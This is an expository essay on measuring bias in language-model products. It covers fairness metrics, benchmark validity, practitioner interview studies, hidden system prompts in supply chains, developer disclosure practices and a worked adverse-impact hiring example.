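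Maria also never used the assistant. If a company knew every user's gender, it could check whether the assistant works equally well for male and female managers, but that check would not show how the assistant describes women.

One reference doesn't prove that the assistant is biased, since it might write the same sort of thing about men. To find out, a team could send the request 200 times with women's names and 200 times with men's, then count the references that mention leadership. If 120 of the women's references mention it and 180 of the men's do, the rates are 60% and 90%, a ratio of 0.67. A toolkit such as Fairlearn could calculate these figures, but somebody has to think of counting leadership first, and then a person or a program has to read all 400 references. The count would also miss the stereotyping if the assistant credited women with leading but called them bossy.

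Voria, De Lucia and colleagues (2026) also argue, in *Bias Ahead*, that standard fairness metrics don't capture tone, framing and omission. They gave three small open models 500 prompts on subjects such as religion, grief and disability, three times each, and rated all 4,500 answers by hand. The answers were often factually correct but didn't take account of what was delicate about the question. This problem is broader than unfairness, since a cold answer to a grieving person is bad even if everyone gets the same one.

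Deleting the sensitive attribute is a common mistake with classifiers, and with text it is barely possible. *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (Anthis, Lum and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a sentence saying that Alice had an easy time on a trip to South America because she grew up in Portugal. Replacing "Portugal" with "a country" removes the hint that she went to Brazil, where people speak Portuguese. Language models can also predict a writer's age, location and gender from ordinary Reddit posts.

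Anthis and colleagues argue that nobody can make a general-purpose model fair in every context, because there are too many combinations of people, uses and sensitive attributes. They recommend testing in particular contexts instead. A product team should be better able to do this than the company that trained the model, because the team knows what the product is for.

### Tests that don't predict behaviour in use

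Researchers have published many bias benchmarks, which are ready-made tests that combine a dataset with a metric. One tests whether a model can identify who "she" refers to in the sentence "The physician hired the secretary because she was overwhelmed with clients." The answer is the physician, but a model that associates doctors with men may choose the secretary.

Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in Language Models*, checked whether standard bias tests predict what a model does in more realistic use. They ran three of these tests on seven models, then had the models write bedtime stories, descriptions of imaginary users and exercises for people learning English. All six evaluations measured how the models linked gender with occupations. The model that looked least biased on a standard test was also the least biased on a realistic task no more often than the one time in seven expected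 by chance.

The realistic tasks were also largely uncorrelated with each other, so a team that generates bedtime stories can't rely on a test of language exercises. Seven models are too few to rule out a weak relationship, and the experiment covered only one kind of bias. But Jin, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Social Bias Benchmark for Generation*, also got inconsistent results when they compared a multiple-choice test with one in which models continued a story.

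### Why practitioners leave public tests alone

*Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms* (Harvey, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 12 people who evaluated language-model systems for representational harms, such as stereotyping and demeaning language. Six worked at large technology companies, three at AI start-ups, two at large companies in other industries and one at a nonprofit. In hour-long interviews between June and August 2024, the participants described how they had measured these harms and which public datasets, metrics, tools and benchmarks they had considered. The researchers also asked about seven qualities of these instruments, including whether they measure what people think they measure and whether anyone can act on the results.

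No more than two of the 12 participants used the same instrument. Every participant had rejected at least one instrument, and five had found none they could use.

Some instruments were not useful. One participant examined a dataset meant to reveal gender bias in hate-speech detection software and found that "the samples were often not about gender biases at all" but merely contained words related to gender. Another found nonsensical rows in every public benchmark and began to doubt the rest. Other instruments may have been sound but didn't match the product. One team needed tests for workplace situations, but the available ones covered general chat.

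Half the participants were uncomfortable using any public datasets, because a model might have been trained on them. A lender can avoid this problem by holding back some of its own records for testing. A team that uses a language model usually doesn't know what the model was trained on, so a good score may only mean that the training data included the test answers.

Participants also struggled to interpret results. One said that you end up with a number and have to ask "when will this number become problematic?" Some gave low priority to measuring harms they had no clear way to fix. This saves time, but the hardest problems may go unnoticed.

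Teams left other potentially useful instruments unused. One company had promised customers not to disclose their data, so its staff could not send that data to outside tools. Another participant's team had to create its own version of a dataset because it wasn't allowed to use the original. A third participant thought suitable resources probably existed but rarely had time to look for them, so the team usually made its own. Workplace habits could also be an obstacle. One start-up tested its product like ordinary software, with a short list of cases it must always pass. A participant there wanted "the 30 cases that should not fail if we change anything", but the physician benchmark has 3,160 sentences and no guidance on which 30 to choose.

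Harvey and colleagues want the designers of these instruments to define the harm before measuring it. Stereotypes can be flattering, so a test that detects only insults would miss the description of Maria as "warm". Designers should also publish evidence that the instrument works, along with typical scores, so that a team with a score of 0.3 can tell whether that is unusual. They should also build instruments from separate parts that a team can change and run on its own computers. The team would then have to check that the adapted version still measures the right thing.

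The proposals are sensible, and running a tool locally would help the company that had promised to protect its customers' data. But adapting and rechecking an instrument takes time, and some participants didn't have time even to look for one. The researchers accept that designers can't solve this alone and that companies and regulators also need to remove barriers. Nobody has yet shown that instruments built this way get more use.

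The study can't show how common these problems are. Harvey and colleagues sent unsolicited emails to 73 people, which led to one interview, and many people declined because of confidentiality agreements. Those who took part may have had more trouble than most. All the interviews were in English. One participant had thought about building an instrument in a less widely used European language but gave up because few people would adopt it.

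### Building on another company's model

Many product teams build around a supplier's language model, which they prompt over the internet, instead of training their own. For *Results-Actionability Gap*, Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 practitioners, most of whom worked this way, between February and May 2025. The interviews covered evaluation in general, not just fairness. Seventeen of the 19 had trouble turning their evaluation results into improvements.

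One practitioner had tested a chatbot with a young Black woman, who found it patronising. The team hadn't noticed this and wanted to fix it, but they couldn't tell from her feedback what to change. The cause could have been their instructions, the personality they had given the chatbot, the length of its replies or the model itself. Another said that a bad result might come from a combination of six components. If each had only two settings, the team would have 2⁶ = 64 versions to compare and would need many outputs from each because the text varies.

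Van der Maden and colleagues recommend changing one thing at a time and keeping only the changes that help. This works if only one component causes the problem. But suppose the chatbot's instructions and the documents it draws on are each enough to make it patronising. Rewriting the instructions doesn't help, so the team restores the old ones. Replacing the documents doesn't help either, so the team restores those too. The team has now wrongly ruled out both causes, although changing both at once would have solved the problem.

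Twelve of the 19 began with "vibe checks", in which they tried the product and judged whether the results felt right. Van der Maden and colleagues defend these checks as necessary for systems with no single correct output. They have a point, since a standard metric probably wouldn't have detected that the chatbot was patronising, but the team's own impressions hadn't either. Informal checks depend heavily on who does them, and a team that tests only on itself will keep the blind spots that practitioners complained about in 2019.

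Other companies may also have added instructions that the team can't see. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a company gives the model before the user types anything. *Position is Power* (2025) points out that several companies in a supply chain can each add one, but each can see only its own. If the product starts to treat a group badly, a company can't tell whether the cause is its own instructions, another company's, or a combination of them.

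Suppliers could help by publishing what they know about their models' biases. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, scored 186 reports that developers had released with their models, from 0 for no evaluation to 3 for a detailed one, with 1 for a vague mention. For bias, the quarterly average was between 0.8 and 1.0 in the year to June 2024 and between 0.2 and 0.6 in the following year. It rose to 1.09 in the third quarter of 2025, but that figure covers only 11 models. One developer told the researchers that bias was not a priority and that they played it down in the current political climate.

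Outside evaluators published much more detail than developers, with average scores of 2.64 and 0.77 respectively across bias and six other topics. The comparison favours outside evaluators because the researchers found most of the outside work by searching for evaluations of these topics. The scores also measure how much detail a report gives, not the quality of the evaluation.

A supplier can't remove bias from its model for every product that uses it. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) gives the example of a model altered so that it never produces racist language, which might then be unable to find clauses in old property deeds that barred people of certain races from living in a house. The paper therefore argues that suppliers' responsibility for fairness is mostly indirect, and that reporting general links between a model's behaviour and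 particular groups is useful because it helps others know where to look.

### When the parts pass and the product fails

Hiring software often combines parts from several suppliers, such as a program that reads CVs and a model that ranks them. Sharma and Molamohammadi (2026) reviewed research and law on these systems in *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution*. They warn that a part may seem unbiased by itself but contribute to discrimination once an employer combines it with others.

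Suppose a supplier tests its ranking model on 100 applicants from each of two groups:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who score 55 | 50 | 80 |
| Applicants who score 65 | 50 | 0 |
| Applicants who score 80 | 0 | 20 |
| Average score | 60 | 60 |
| Interviewed if the cut-off is 60 | 50 | 20 |
| Interviewed if the cut-off is 70 | 0 | 20 |

The supplier compares the groups' average scores and finds no gap. But if an employer interviews everyone who scores above 60, the adverse impact ratio for group B is 0.4, half the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8. With a cut-off of 70, only people from group B get interviews. The supplier doesn't know which cut-off the employer will choose, and the employer can't see how the model calculates its scores.

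The law may still hold the employer responsible. New York City requires employers to publish yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools but puts no duty on the suppliers, who can refuse to take part by citing trade secrets. Sharma and Molamohammadi cite research that found only 5% of employers had posted the audit. They also argue that even if everyone cooperated, no single company could see enough to audit the whole system. This seems too pessimistic, because cooperating companies could run the assembled system on the employer's applicants and compare the results. It would be harder to get them to cooperate and to repeat the test whenever one of them updates its part.

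### Old obstacles and new ones

The pressure to deliver has changed little since product teams described it in 2019. *Beyond the Algorithm*, a doctoral dissertation on professionals' experience of AI bias (Malone-Gawu, 2025), reports interviews with nine practitioners, although its table of participants lists ten. One said that people may see a bias and point it out but "must still deliver the product". Another said that ethical checks slow things down and come second to deadlines. The one exception was a participant who described ethics checks built into the team's regular work cycle. Malone-Gawu recruited participants partly through referrals and asked about AI in general, so the interviews can't show whether language models have made the pressure worse.

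Several other obstacles are also familiar, such as lack of time, overly general tools and doubt about how large a gap should worry a team. Recommender teams already had to work without a correct answer to compare outputs against, and language models have made that problem common to many more products.

The team's ability to fix the problems it finds has changed more. The most common remedy in 2019 was to collect more training data, but a team that rents a model generally can't change the data behind it. One of Malone-Gawu's participants complained that an image generator kept producing "the same look" even when prompts asked for a wider range of people. The participant blamed the training data, but a user can only reword the prompt. Public agencies had a similar problem with models they bought from vendors, but it is now an ordinary part of building a product. A newer difficulty is not knowing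 whether the test was in the model's training data.

Teams that tested classifiers often couldn't find out which users belonged to which group. This is less of an obstacle when testing how an assistant describes women, because a team can write prompts about a fictional woman and needs nobody's personal data. The team would still need real people to learn whether the assistant patronises them.
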